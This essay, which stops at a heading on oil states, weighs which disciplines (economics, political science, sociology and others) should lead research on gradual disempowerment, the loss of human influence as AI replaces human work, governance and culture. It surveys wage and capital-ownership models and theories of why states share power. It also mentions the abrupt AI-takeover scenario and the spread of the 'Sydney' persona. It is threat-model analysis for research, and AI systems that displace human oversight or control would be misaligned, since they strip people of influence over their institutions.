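# Which disciplines should lead research on gradual disempowerment by AI

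## What gradual disempowerment is, and what it means for a discipline to own it

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental, eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an alternative to the two dangers that had occupied most research on catastrophic AI risk: people misusing AI, for example to build a biological weapon, and an AI system deceiving its developers and then abruptly seizing control. In its scenario, which requires neither, companies, government offices and individuals hand over one task after another because a machine does it better or for less money, and over the years institutions stop depending on people.

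The scenario involves wages, taxation, armies, elections, friendship and art, and no university department covers them all. Who should lead the research is an open question that depends on exactly what the argument claims.

### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues begin with societal systems, which are large structures, such as an economy, a state or a culture, that shape people's lives and that people shape in turn. They call a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. They argue that today's systems are fairly well aligned in this sense. They do not claim that the systems are just, and they do not think the alignment is automatic.

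Two mechanisms keep societal systems serving people. Explicit control is the deliberate steering of these systems through means such as voting, law and consumer choice. Implicit alignment is their tendency to serve people because they need people's work, taxes, loyalty or attention. For example, a government that needs skilled taxpayers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools even if nobody can vote it out. "Gradual Disempowerment" gives more weight to implicit alignment and suggests that it is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.

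Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to others. Calculators did the arithmetic, for example, but someone still had to know which sum to do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, would compete with them for the new tasks too. Competition then pushes firms and states to rely less on people, because a firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a state that relies on human officials and officers risks falling behind its rivals.

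As the need for people shrinks, implicit alignment weakens. Explicit control weakens too, because much of it also depends on people being needed. A strike hurts only an employer who needs the strikers' work, and a boycott hurts only a company that needs the boycotters' purchases. Elections may continue while politicians turn to AI systems for advice on what the existing law is, which laws to pass and how to write them.

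The economic argument is that people influence what gets produced mainly by spending their wages. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because the customer has money, and she has money mainly because somebody pays for her work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work, has stayed near 60% for over a century. If firms buy AI labour instead, people lose those wages and producers lose much of their reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps through capital ownership or a basic income, but control a shrinking share of a growing economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

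For the state, the nearest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends little on taxing its citizens, so it can be less responsive to them. A government that drew its revenue from AI profits would be in a similar position. Automated security forces would make this worse, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders.

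Culture is the least familiar of the three cases. "Gradual Disempowerment" treats ideas, customs and beliefs as variants that compete to spread, some by benefiting the people who hold them and some by exploiting them. Until now every variant has needed human hosts, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on cultural material would make variants less dependent on people, so a ruinous ideology could more easily outlast its followers. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their exchanges with it, newspapers covered it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because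 machines reproduce it easily.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the three systems will correct each other, for example by the state taxing AI companies and sharing out the proceeds. One system can influence another for harm as easily as for good. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its profits to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also create one in another. If citizens live on payments from the state, they lose their economic leverage over the government, and the government gains leverage over them. Losses of human influence in one system therefore spread to the others, and people may end up without the means to reverse them.

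All of these steps could happen even if technical alignment, the part of computer science that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, succeeded completely. The most natural objection is that loyal AI advisers would warn people in time. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he regards such advice as the biggest reason for hope. He gave two reasons why it might not be enough. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as before a world war, and governments may not let citizens have AI systems that are good at organising protests against them. He left open whether the advice would overcome these obstacles, and the paper does not settle the question either.

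### What kind of work the paper is, and who wrote it

The paper is a conceptual argument. It cites statistics and historical studies, and its one chart, of wages under automation, is a simplified illustration that borrows from other people's simulations. It proposes measures such as the AI share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of widely consumed content that people create, and the complexity of legislation, but it reports no measurements of its own on any of these. A version appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 as a position paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. One of the co-authors later wrote in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* that the paper had mostly described how things might go wrong. The post lists follow-up projects,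 and its author expects that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours, which suggests that much elementary work remained.

Some steps in the argument have more support than others. A long literature supports the claim that states have given more to their citizens when they needed them, and historians and political scientists can test it. The claim that this link would break once AI replaced the citizens is an extrapolation. "Gradual Disempowerment" states that nobody has seen a society without implicit alignment. This explains why people might miss the danger, but it also means that no past case shows the danger in full.

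The six authors came mostly from AI research and the organisations around it, and none listed a department of economics, political science or sociology. Jan Kulveit listed the ACS research group at Charles University in Prague. Nora Ammann listed the same group and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder of research. Raymond Douglas was at Telic Research, and Deger Turan was at the AI Objectives Institute and the forecasting platform Metaculus. David Krueger was at the University of Montreal and Mila, an AI research institute there, and Duvenaud was at the University of Toronto.

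The notes to the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover* describe Duvenaud as an associate professor of computer science and statistics. Forethought mentions his extended sabbatical on the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic. He told 80,000 Hours that tenure let him pursue a direction in which he may have no particular expertise, and he credited the cultural part of the argument to Kulveit.

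"Gradual Disempowerment" draws on work outside its authors' fields. Its account of state-building comes from the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, its theory of cultural evolution from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, and much of its economics from Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. The paper also says the work will need economics, political science, sociology, cultural studies, complex systems, anthropology and institutional theory, but it does not say which of these should lead.

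### What it means to own a research question

A discipline owns a research question when it sets the question's main concepts, methods and standards of evidence, and trains and hires the people who work on it. The metaphor has a history in sociology. Gusfield's *The Culture of Public Problems* has a section on "The Ownership of Public Problems", and Abbott's *The System of Professions* describes professions as rivals for jurisdiction over problems that their expertise can solve. Sometimes one profession takes over problems from another, as psychotherapists did from the clergy, and sometimes two professions agree to divide them, as lawyers and accountants did. A change of owner can also change the remedy, as when psychotherapists began to diagnose and treat problems that people had once taken to a pastor.

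Academic disciplines compete less openly, but ownership has similar effects there. The discipline that owns a problem decides what counts as evidence. An economist may want a formal model or a large dataset where a historian would accept a careful comparison of four countries, and work that doesn't meet the owner's standard tends to go unread. The risk is greatest when the owner rarely cites other fields. A study of leading journals by Marion Fourcade, Etienne Ollion and Yann Algan, reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2015), found that economists almost exclusively cite each other. If economists owned gradual disempowerment and kept citing mainly each other, a finding about armies or friendship would have trouble reaching the people who set the research agenda.

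Ownership also determines what researchers hold fixed, because every study holds some things constant to examine others, and each discipline has its own habits about which. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for taking current attitudes for granted and describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Whether or not he is right, his criticism shows how a change of discipline would change the scenario. A sociologist would let resistance vary and study how that altered the society's course.

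*Disciplines, specialties, professions and discourses in knowledge organization (KO)* quotes Mattei Dogan's definition of a discipline as a unit of teaching as well as research. When a discipline owns a question, its members therefore write the courses on it, examine the doctorates and fill the posts. Duvenaud could change direction because he had tenure. A doctoral student who wants to do the same needs a supervisor and, later, a hiring committee that recognises the work as belonging to its subject.

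Ownership may matter most for remedies, because the discipline that owns the question defines the harm, and that definition determines whether a policy worked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recasts the economic part of the argument as a risk pathway, a diagram safety engineers use to trace a hazard to a harm. Capable AI comes into widespread use, it displaces workers, and the workers can no longer afford what they need to survive. The harm here is destitution, so the remedies include making sure that people's needs are met, and a generous basic income would count as a success. Kulveit and colleagues also start with displaced workers, but they define the harm as the loss of influence, which the same basic income might deepen by making citizens dependent on the state.

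There is a good case against any one discipline owning gradual disempowerment. Jacobs (2021), in *In Defense of Disciplines*, quotes the psychologist Stanley Milgram's hope that a research topic would not become the "private property" of a single discipline, with "no trespassing" notices. He also quotes Muzafer and Carolyn Sherif's observation that people do not arrange their problems along academic lines. But *Ajurisdiction*, which builds on Abbott's work, traces the fragmentation of sociological knowledge to the absence of professional responsibility, and research on gradual disempowerment could fragment in the same way if no discipline is responsible for it. Ownership can also be partial, so one discipline might set the standard of evidence for wages and another for the conduct of states.

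### Four questions for five disciplines

Whether a discipline should own all of gradual disempowerment, or some part of it, depends on how well its practitioners can answer four questions.

- Which mechanism can it explain? The argument contains several: the replacement of workers, the weakening of the state's need for citizens, the change in how culture spreads, and the passage of losses from one system to another.
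- What can it measure? Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the obvious indicators cut both ways, since a person who decides everything with the help of AI may be gaining power or losing it. Even the human share of GDP could mislead, he added, if AI-human hybrids won the right to count as human.
- What does it take as given? A model that assumes secure property rights cannot show how people might lose their property.
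- Can it judge a remedy? This means saying whether a policy would restore people's influence or only their income, and whether it would last under competition.

The answers also show where each specialist leaves a difficulty to someone else. Answers will differ within a discipline too. Abbott argues in *Chaos of Disciplines* that the same oppositions of thought and method recur in different disciplines and at every scale within them, so "the economists' view" is always a simplification.

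Economists study how people and firms produce and exchange things, and they can model what happens to wages and capital ownership when machines can do the work. Political scientists study power and government, including the conditions under which rulers share power with the ruled. Sociologists study groups, institutions and conflict, including how people might interpret AI and organise against it. Complex-systems scientists use mathematics and simulation to study systems with many interacting parts, especially feedback loops, in which the effects of a change strengthen or dampen it. Technical alignment researchers study the AI systems themselves, and some of them have begun to look for disempowerment in how people use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines it in real conversations with AI models, and treats the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as a more permanent and structural form of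 disempowerment.

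## Economics: models of wages and capital ownership when machines can do all work

The argument for gradual disempowerment begins with AI replacing paid workers, which economists were studying before the argument had a name. A few have modeled an economy in which machines can do every job and worked out what people would earn. These models are useful because they show which facts future wages depend on, though they can't predict when AGI will arrive.

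### When labour stops being scarce

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all human work into tasks much smaller than the duties in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing a slide and reading the expression on a student's face. Each task has a level of complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs to perform it. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level, and that level rises exponentially, as the performance of computer chips has.

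When work is divided into small enough tasks, new jobs contain no new tasks. Prompt engineering, the job of writing good instructions for chatbots, is only as old as chatbots, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did before. A machine that could do every existing tiny task could therefore also do jobs that nobody has invented yet. This is an answer to the common argument that automation is not a worry because new jobs have always replaced old ones.

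The economy in the model needs every kind of task, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. Machines do the automated tasks exactly as well as people, and people must do the others. Call the amount of capital K, the amount of labour L, and the fraction of tasks that machines can do Φ. Capital spread over the automated tasks comes to K/Φ per task, and labour spread over the remaining tasks comes to L/(1 − Φ). Workers earn more than machines as long as each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour, which gives the condition

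K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

While the condition holds, labour is scarce and employers pay a premium for it. Once it fails, too many workers compete for the tasks only humans can do, so some have to take work that machines also do, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. The premium can disappear before machines can do every task. With equal amounts of capital and labour, it disappears when machines can do half of all tasks, and with ten times as much capital as labour, it lasts until they can do ten elevenths.

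Wages are a poor early indicator of gradual disempowerment, since they can keep rising until shortly before they fall sharply. Early automation raises wages because plentiful machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They begin to fall when machines can do about 83%, and the total drop is roughly 85%.

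Investment can delay or prevent the fall, because building more machines raises K and makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. Suppose that some tasks always remain too hard for machines, and that the fraction left to people shrinks at a steady rate. With the values from their simulations, the formulas imply that wages keep pace with output if that fraction shrinks by less than 9% a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still rise, but more slowly than output. Above 18%, automation outpaces capital accumulation, and wages drop to what a machine earns and stay there.

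In the paper's proposition, labour's share of income approaches 100% in the middle range, which must be a slip. By the paper's formulas, if the human fraction shrank by 12% a year, wages would grow by 12% a year and output by 18%. Labour's share would therefore fall towards zero, even as wages doubled about every six years.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, with very different outcomes for wages. In the first, 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, and output and wages both grow at around 2% a year, much as they have for a century in rich countries. The next two use the May 2023 estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. If machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise a little, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. The simulation's inputs imply a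 wage of about 1.4 units at the start and 0.5 after the collapse, so a worker keeps a little over a third of her original pay in an economy that eventually grows by 18% a year. In the fourth scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages also collapse, but begin to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) retells these scenarios for a policy audience and concludes that economic policy has to be adaptive. It can hardly conclude more than that, because the outcome depends on how complexity is distributed across human tasks. This distribution is the fact that matters most for wages, but Korinek and Suh cannot determine it, so they assume it in each scenario.

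### The price of a replaceable hour

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines where the economy ends up, assuming that every kind of work can be done with some finite amount of compute and that total compute keeps growing without limit. Restrepo teaches at Yale and sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.

He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. His examples of bottlenecks include energy, food, science and national security. Supplementary work might include hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics. His main result is that machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them.

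This seems to contradict comparative advantage, the textbook principle that two trading partners both gain when each specialises in what it does relatively well. The principle implies that people would always keep some necessary jobs to themselves, however good the machines become. Restrepo answers that the human part of the work could not grow. If only people produced energy, for example, while machines did everything else, the supply of everything else would keep expanding but the supply of energy would not. Eventually it would be worthwhile to use some of the machines to produce energy.

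Once that has happened, and leaving supplementary work aside, output follows a simple equation:

Y = A × (Q + H).

Here Y is output, Q is the total amount of compute, H is all human work measured by the compute needed to replace it, and A is the output per unit of compute. Before AGI, compute and human skill multiply each other's value, so more computers make workers more productive. After AGI, their contributions to output only add together, so a worker earns A times the compute needed to do her work, and a new data centre does not raise her pay.

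The labour share is then H/(Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers could one day perform 10^54. Ten billion people at the upper figure would together perform 10^28, or one part in 10^26 of the total.

Suppose an AI system can do an hour of a worker's job for $5, and the price halves every year. Employers then have no reason to pay that worker more than $5 an hour in the first year, $2.50 in the second or $1.25 in the third. Suppose also that every worker faces this wage ceiling and earns exactly that amount, that working hours don't change, that wages start at half of output, and that output grows by 20% a year.

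| Year | Ceiling on the hourly wage | Output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | $2.50 | 120 | 21% |
| 3 | $1.25 | 144 | 9% |

The example's result depends on its assumption that other prices stay the same. In Restrepo's equation, if AI becomes twice as efficient at one person's job only, her wage halves. If it becomes twice as efficient at every job, each unit of compute also yields twice as much output, so her wage buys as much as before. Workers lose most when AI lowers the cost of doing their job faster than it lowers the prices of the things they buy. Rent is the obvious worry, since AI can do an architect's work more easily than it can make land.

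### Scarce compute and jobs reserved for people

If compute is scarce, firms may leave a job to people even when AI could do it, because the compute is worth more elsewhere. Restrepo finds that in this case the transition is smooth. Total wages rise throughout, and workers have time to move to other tasks as each one is automated. If compute is plentiful but firms don't yet know how to automate a job, the transition is abrupt. When a new AI system takes over the last task in an occupation, pay in that occupation drops at once to the cost of the compute needed to do the work. Korinek and Suh also find that a shortage of chips can delay automation. When AI suddenly becomes able to do a large block of tasks, people continue doing them until firms have built the compute. The delay is temporary because firms can always build more.

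Scarcity of resources that nobody can produce hurts workers. Adding a fixed resource such as minerals changes the outcome of Korinek and Suh's most benign scenario, in which some work always remains for humans. When the resource accounts for 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years and labour loses its premium after 25. The shortage slows the building of machines, so automation outpaces the accumulation of capital.

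Society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers. They also model a government that holds back automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, it would start to intervene after about 14 years, and wages would then keep rising instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had.

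In Restrepo's model, machines could do the supplementary work and are allowed to, but people do it because they are cheaper. If their wages rose to the cost of the necessary compute, firms would automate that work too. A preference for human workers therefore protects wages only if it holds however good or cheap machines become, or if the law enforces it. Korinek and Suh give reasons to doubt that it would hold. For instance, if AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving cases to people.

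Neither model includes competition between states. A state that gave up most of its potential output would soon be weaker than one that did not. Reserving jobs would be much easier to sustain if all the major powers agreed to do it.

### Why a small labour share need not mean poverty

A small share of a very large income can still be a lot of money. Restrepo proves that in his model workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. He considers a case where some workers leave to set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If they could make more there than they earned outside, the economy could raise its output by letting them go, and an efficient economy would already have done so. Their wages outside must therefore be at least as high as what they could make in the zone.

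This result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations because Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages never fall below what workers would earn if machines could do nothing. In both models, someone whose salary depends on working with today's computers could therefore lose most of it, but she wouldn't end up worse off than she would have been without the machines.

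Even that guarantee depends on a zone without AGI having land and energy, which the AGI economy would also be bidding for. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if the economy relies on other scarce resources. He replies that the combined income from wages, land and similar resources would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." But land, unlike labour, is something many people don't own. If the AGI economy outbid them for land and energy, they would suffer what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment.

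Korinek and Suh's model has a single representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so it cannot show how a collapse in wages affects people who own little or no capital. When wages collapse in the model, the household receives the return on the machines instead and ends up richer. Not all real households own capital, so whether a low labour share leaves people comfortable or poor depends on who owns the capital and how governments respond.

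### Who would own the machines

The most widely discussed attempt to work this out is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from the end of 2025 by Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster. The essay begins with Thomas Piketty's claim, in a 2013 book, that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated unless wars or taxes interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel think this was not true in the past but probably will be in the future.

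Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because capital has needed labour. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulated hammers, the return on hammers fell and the wages of people who could swing them rose. The evidence for this is good. Among other sources, they cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. If robots could swing the hammers, a shortage of labour would no longer hold down the return on capital. The share of income going to capital, which has historically stayed between 20% and 40% in rich countries, would then rise towards 100%.

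At that point the distribution of income would follow the distribution of wealth, which is much more unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Even these figures overstate how well owning capital would protect people. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots. Shares in companies would gain more, but about 42% of Americans owned none in 2022. The newest AI companies are often private, so ordinary savers can't buy shares in them. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

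The same reasoning applies to countries. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines for their underused workers to use, and this stops working once the machines need no workers. Natural resources would not make up for the loss, since they account for only around 5% of world income.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The tax has to be worldwide because investors can move capital abroad, and they can do so faster when returns are higher. If an investor has equal amounts of capital at home and abroad and sends all new investment abroad, she will have twice as much there as at home in around a decade at a 5% annual return, but within a year at 100%. A country that welcomed this capital could soon outgrow all the others combined, and they would then be unable to punish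 it.

In January 2026 they added a note for economists. They argued that a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds paid out equally to everyone, would damage growth less than a tax on capital. It would keep everyone fed, but ownership would still become more concentrated. Only redistributing the capital itself, they argued, would keep what they call "real power" widely spread. These two writers on economics are judging remedies by influence as well as income, as Kulveit and colleagues ask.

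Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, responds to two claims in Trammell and Patel's essay, that labour's share will go to zero and that a global capital tax is then the only remedy. He complains that he kept losing track of the separate parts of the argument. The parts are indeed separate. Trammell and Patel themselves say that if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax, inequality would settle at a very high level even with full automation. For it to keep growing, the rich must also keep saving more or investing better than everyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains more broadly that the key assumptions in economic arguments about AI often go unstated and sometimes unnoticed.

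### From a handful of economists to a conference volume

Early in 2025 Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking gradual disempowerment seriously. By that October the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of research economists, was issuing papers for a conference volume called *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. Restrepo's paper is its ninth chapter. The economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise him in a published response, *Discussion*, for defining AGI in economic terms, which they say makes a rigorous discussion possible.

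The volume presents full automation to economists in their usual format and with the same rigour, which is how a discipline begins to treat a question as its own. A graduate student who wanted to extend Restrepo's model could easily explain to a supervisor why it counts as economics.

An economist can study full automation without studying disempowerment, so Kulveit's number may still be current. Restrepo's references include *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series about keeping people economically relevant, but not the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He comes closest to their concern on his last page, where he writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that in the AGI world nobody would miss them. He treats this as a question of meaning and purpose, but those people would also have lost the power to strike.

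Economists bring measures that the argument needs. They already track the labour share and the ownership of wealth, and Trammell and Patel's case against Piketty suggests some early signs to watch for. Most inventions today save labour, which suggests that labour is still the scarce input. If engineers turned to saving on machines instead, or if each technical advance began to raise the growth rate permanently, that would suggest labour no longer limited production. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, also discusses how to tell whether capital is becoming able to reproduce itself. These measures show how much the economy depends on people, but not how much say people have in it.

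### What the models hold fixed

Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, complained in May 2025 that many attempts to model the future after AGI treat foundations of society such as property rights as axioms. He expects that by default these foundations will not hold in a way that preserves human influence. The models described here largely make the assumption he criticises. Restrepo's model has competitive markets in which everyone receives the value of what they contribute. Nobody in it can seize a data centre, rewrite the law on who owns land, or prevent people from setting up their zone without AGI. When Korinek and Suh include a government, it wants to raise wages. Whether governments would still want that after they stopped depending on workers is a question for political science.

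The models also treat preferences as fixed. Restrepo considers whether people will always insist on a human therapist, and argues that enough compute could make up for any missing human touch. That may be right, but the cultural part of the gradual disempowerment argument is that AI may change what people want. In a model with fixed preferences, people whom AI had persuaded to prefer machines would be counted as satisfied.

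Models can usefully hold some factors fixed. Korinek and Suh could not have found the condition for scarce labour if property rights had been changing at the same time, and a wage collapse is more worrying if it occurs even with secure property and honest courts. But readers can mistake an assumption for a finding. Restrepo's proof that workers gain assumes that they keep everything they own, so it can't reassure anyone who doubts that they will.

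Some economists do examine the assumption directly. Trammell and Patel discuss the view that democracy spread because industry needed workers who could organise, and would therefore fade once industry stopped needing them. They reply that power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, which may stay widely spread. They suggest that societies would have to preserve a balance of power deliberately, much as people whose jobs no longer keep them fit go to the gym. They offer this as a possibility and do not model it. Widely spread destructive power is also a strange thing to rely on, since the same AI that spread it would give governments a strong reason to suppress it, and Trammell and Patel note elsewhere in the essay that robotic armies could make revolts easier to put down.

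The sharpest criticism from within economics comes from O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that wealthy countries should stop pursuing GDP growth and aim for wellbeing within environmental limits. In their view, the models described above have the wrong objective. They say that macroeconomic models of AI focus mainly on the automation of labour and leave out wider social and environmental effects. They add that markets respond to people's ability to pay, and that advertising shapes what people want, which calls into question the assumption that preferences are fixed.

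Their remedies are closer to those of Kulveit and colleagues than the other economists' are. They argue that redistributing income does not by itself create economic democracy, because it leaves differences in wealth and therefore in power. They would turn the leading AI companies into collectively owned non-profits or bring their work under an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. They prefer guaranteed jobs to a basic income, which they fear would leave people without a purpose. Their supporting evidence is a comparison of 417 occupations. The jobs easiest to automate tended to be the least satisfying on estimates from 2013, but that pattern weakens or even reverses on estimates from 2023, so AI may now displace work that people like.

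Other parts of O'Neill and colleagues' case are weaker. They claim that building AGI in a growth-oriented economy would amount to training it to pursue growth, possibly at humanity's expense. This is an analogy between an economy's goals and a machine's, and they support it with neither a model nor an experiment. Their programme also has the difficulty that Trammell and Patel found with taxing capital. A country that capped its use of energy and compute would grow more slowly than one that did not, and the gap would widen quickly if capital alone drove growth. O'Neill and colleagues want AI governed as a global commons, which would solve this problem if the major powers agreed to it. They say much less about why those powers would agree, or why a government that no longer relied on its citizens' taxes would keep enforcing the limits on their behalf.

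## Political science: do states treat citizens well because they need them?

Political scientists study what makes rulers share wealth and power, which bears on whether a government would keep serving people it no longer needed. In August 2025, David Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for the past 200 or 300 years because those states needed them, and that being needed limits how bad people's lives can get.

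### Being needed and having leverage

Duvenaud argues that liberal democracy spread because it helped states compete with each other. Industrial economies needed skilled workers and mass armies needed willing soldiers, so countries that educated their people and gave them political power became richer and stronger than those that did not. On this view, liberal democracy would stop being useful to states once machines could do the work and the fighting.

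Duvenaud thinks political freedom could even become a handicap for states. Governments now have to let people move around freely to get to work, and they can tolerate protest because most people are too busy to block roads all day. He expects that if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing but free time, a state that allowed as much protest as today would collapse. Wiblin saw a tension in citizens losing their political power just when they were best able to make trouble. Duvenaud replied that this ability would provoke governments to crack down.

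Kulveit and colleagues add voluntary compliance to the list of things states need. Drawing on the political scientist Margaret Levi, they point out that governments mainly rely on it to collect taxes and keep order. Governments also need the loyalty of soldiers and police, who may turn on a government that mistreats the population they come from. They give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of the whole process, since autocrats there invested in schooling and democracy followed after two generations.

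The powerful have also treated many people they needed terribly. The cotton gin made cotton far more profitable in the American South from the 1790s. Planters needed more labour, and the number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. The Black Death made labour scarce across Europe. English peasants used the shortage to escape serfdom, but in much of eastern Europe landlords eventually tightened it. People gain from being needed only if they can withhold what others need from them, and that depends on law and force as well as demand.

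Pensioners neither work nor fight, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit et al. could reply that pensioners' votes count only because the state still depends on everyone else. It is hard to tell which explanation is right while every democracy still has a large workforce.

Some of the supporting history can also be read another way. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan for the idea that states provide universal schooling because they depend on their citizens. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), however, Paglayan argues that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience. A government afraid of its citizens would have that reason to build schools even if it didn't need their skills.

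The decline of mass armies offers a partial test. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, covers the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. It attributes the rise of mass armies to the railway, which let governments move and supply huge forces, and their decline to later technologies that made such forces less useful. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and France and Germany followed decades later. None of them took away the vote, and the number of democracies in the world rose sharply over the last quarter of the twentieth century. The test is only partial because these states still needed workers and taxpayers, but it shows that rights do not disappear every time a state stops needing its citizens for one purpose.

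### Other reasons to share power

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave the best-known rival explanation in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) and developed it in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their model, a rich elite faces a poor majority that can sometimes revolt, for example during a recession. The elite could promise to share its wealth, but everyone knows it would break the promise once the danger passed. Giving the majority the vote makes the promise credible because it hands over control of future taxes. Britain's reform of 1832 fits this account well. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said he was reforming to prevent a revolution.

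In a simple version of their model, the elite receives a fraction θ of national income and a revolt destroys a fraction μ of it. The majority has 1 − θ now and would have 1 − μ after taking over, so a revolt pays when θ is greater than μ. Suppose, in addition, that a revolt succeeds only with probability p and leaves the rebels with nothing if it fails. It then pays when

p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ.

If the elite has 40% of income and a revolt would destroy 20% of all income, the majority can expect to gain from revolting only if its chance of success is above 75%. If automation raised the elite's share to 95%, a chance of just over 6% would be enough. AI would therefore give people more reason to revolt, while automated police and armies would make revolts less likely to succeed. The formula leaves out aversion to risk, and people who lived comfortably on a small share might never accept so low a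 chance. In this theory, the outcome depends on whether automation lowers the chance of success faster than it lowers the chance people need.

South Korea fits this explanation at least as well as Duvenaud's. In June 1987 mass protests pushed its military-backed government into conceding direct presidential elections. Schooling matters in both explanations, in Duvenaud's because it made citizens useful to the state and in this one because it made them dangerous to it.

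The two explanations point to different remedies. If states treat citizens well because citizens are useful, the priority is to keep people employed. If states do so because they fear revolt, it is more important to limit automated policing and keep human soldiers, who can refuse orders, even if nobody else has a job.

A third group of scholars doubts that elites were responding to the poor at all. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of the British elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians would then have to provide public goods such as sanitation instead of favours to a few. Ben Ansell and David Samuels argued in 2014 that newly rich groups demanded representation to stop the state from taking their property. After AGI, the owners of AI companies might demand similar protection against governments, but they would have less reason to demand it for everyone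 else.

Wealth may also protect democracy by itself. In *Modernization* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi examined 135 countries from 1950 to 1990 and found that economic growth did not make dictatorships more likely to become democracies, but that democracies were much more likely to survive in rich countries. No democracy fell with an income per person above Argentina's 1975 level. If income itself is what matters, AGI could help protect democracy by making countries far richer. But most rich countries became rich through their citizens' work, so the data can't separate the effect of income from the effect of states needing their citizens.

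### What happened in countries that lived on oil

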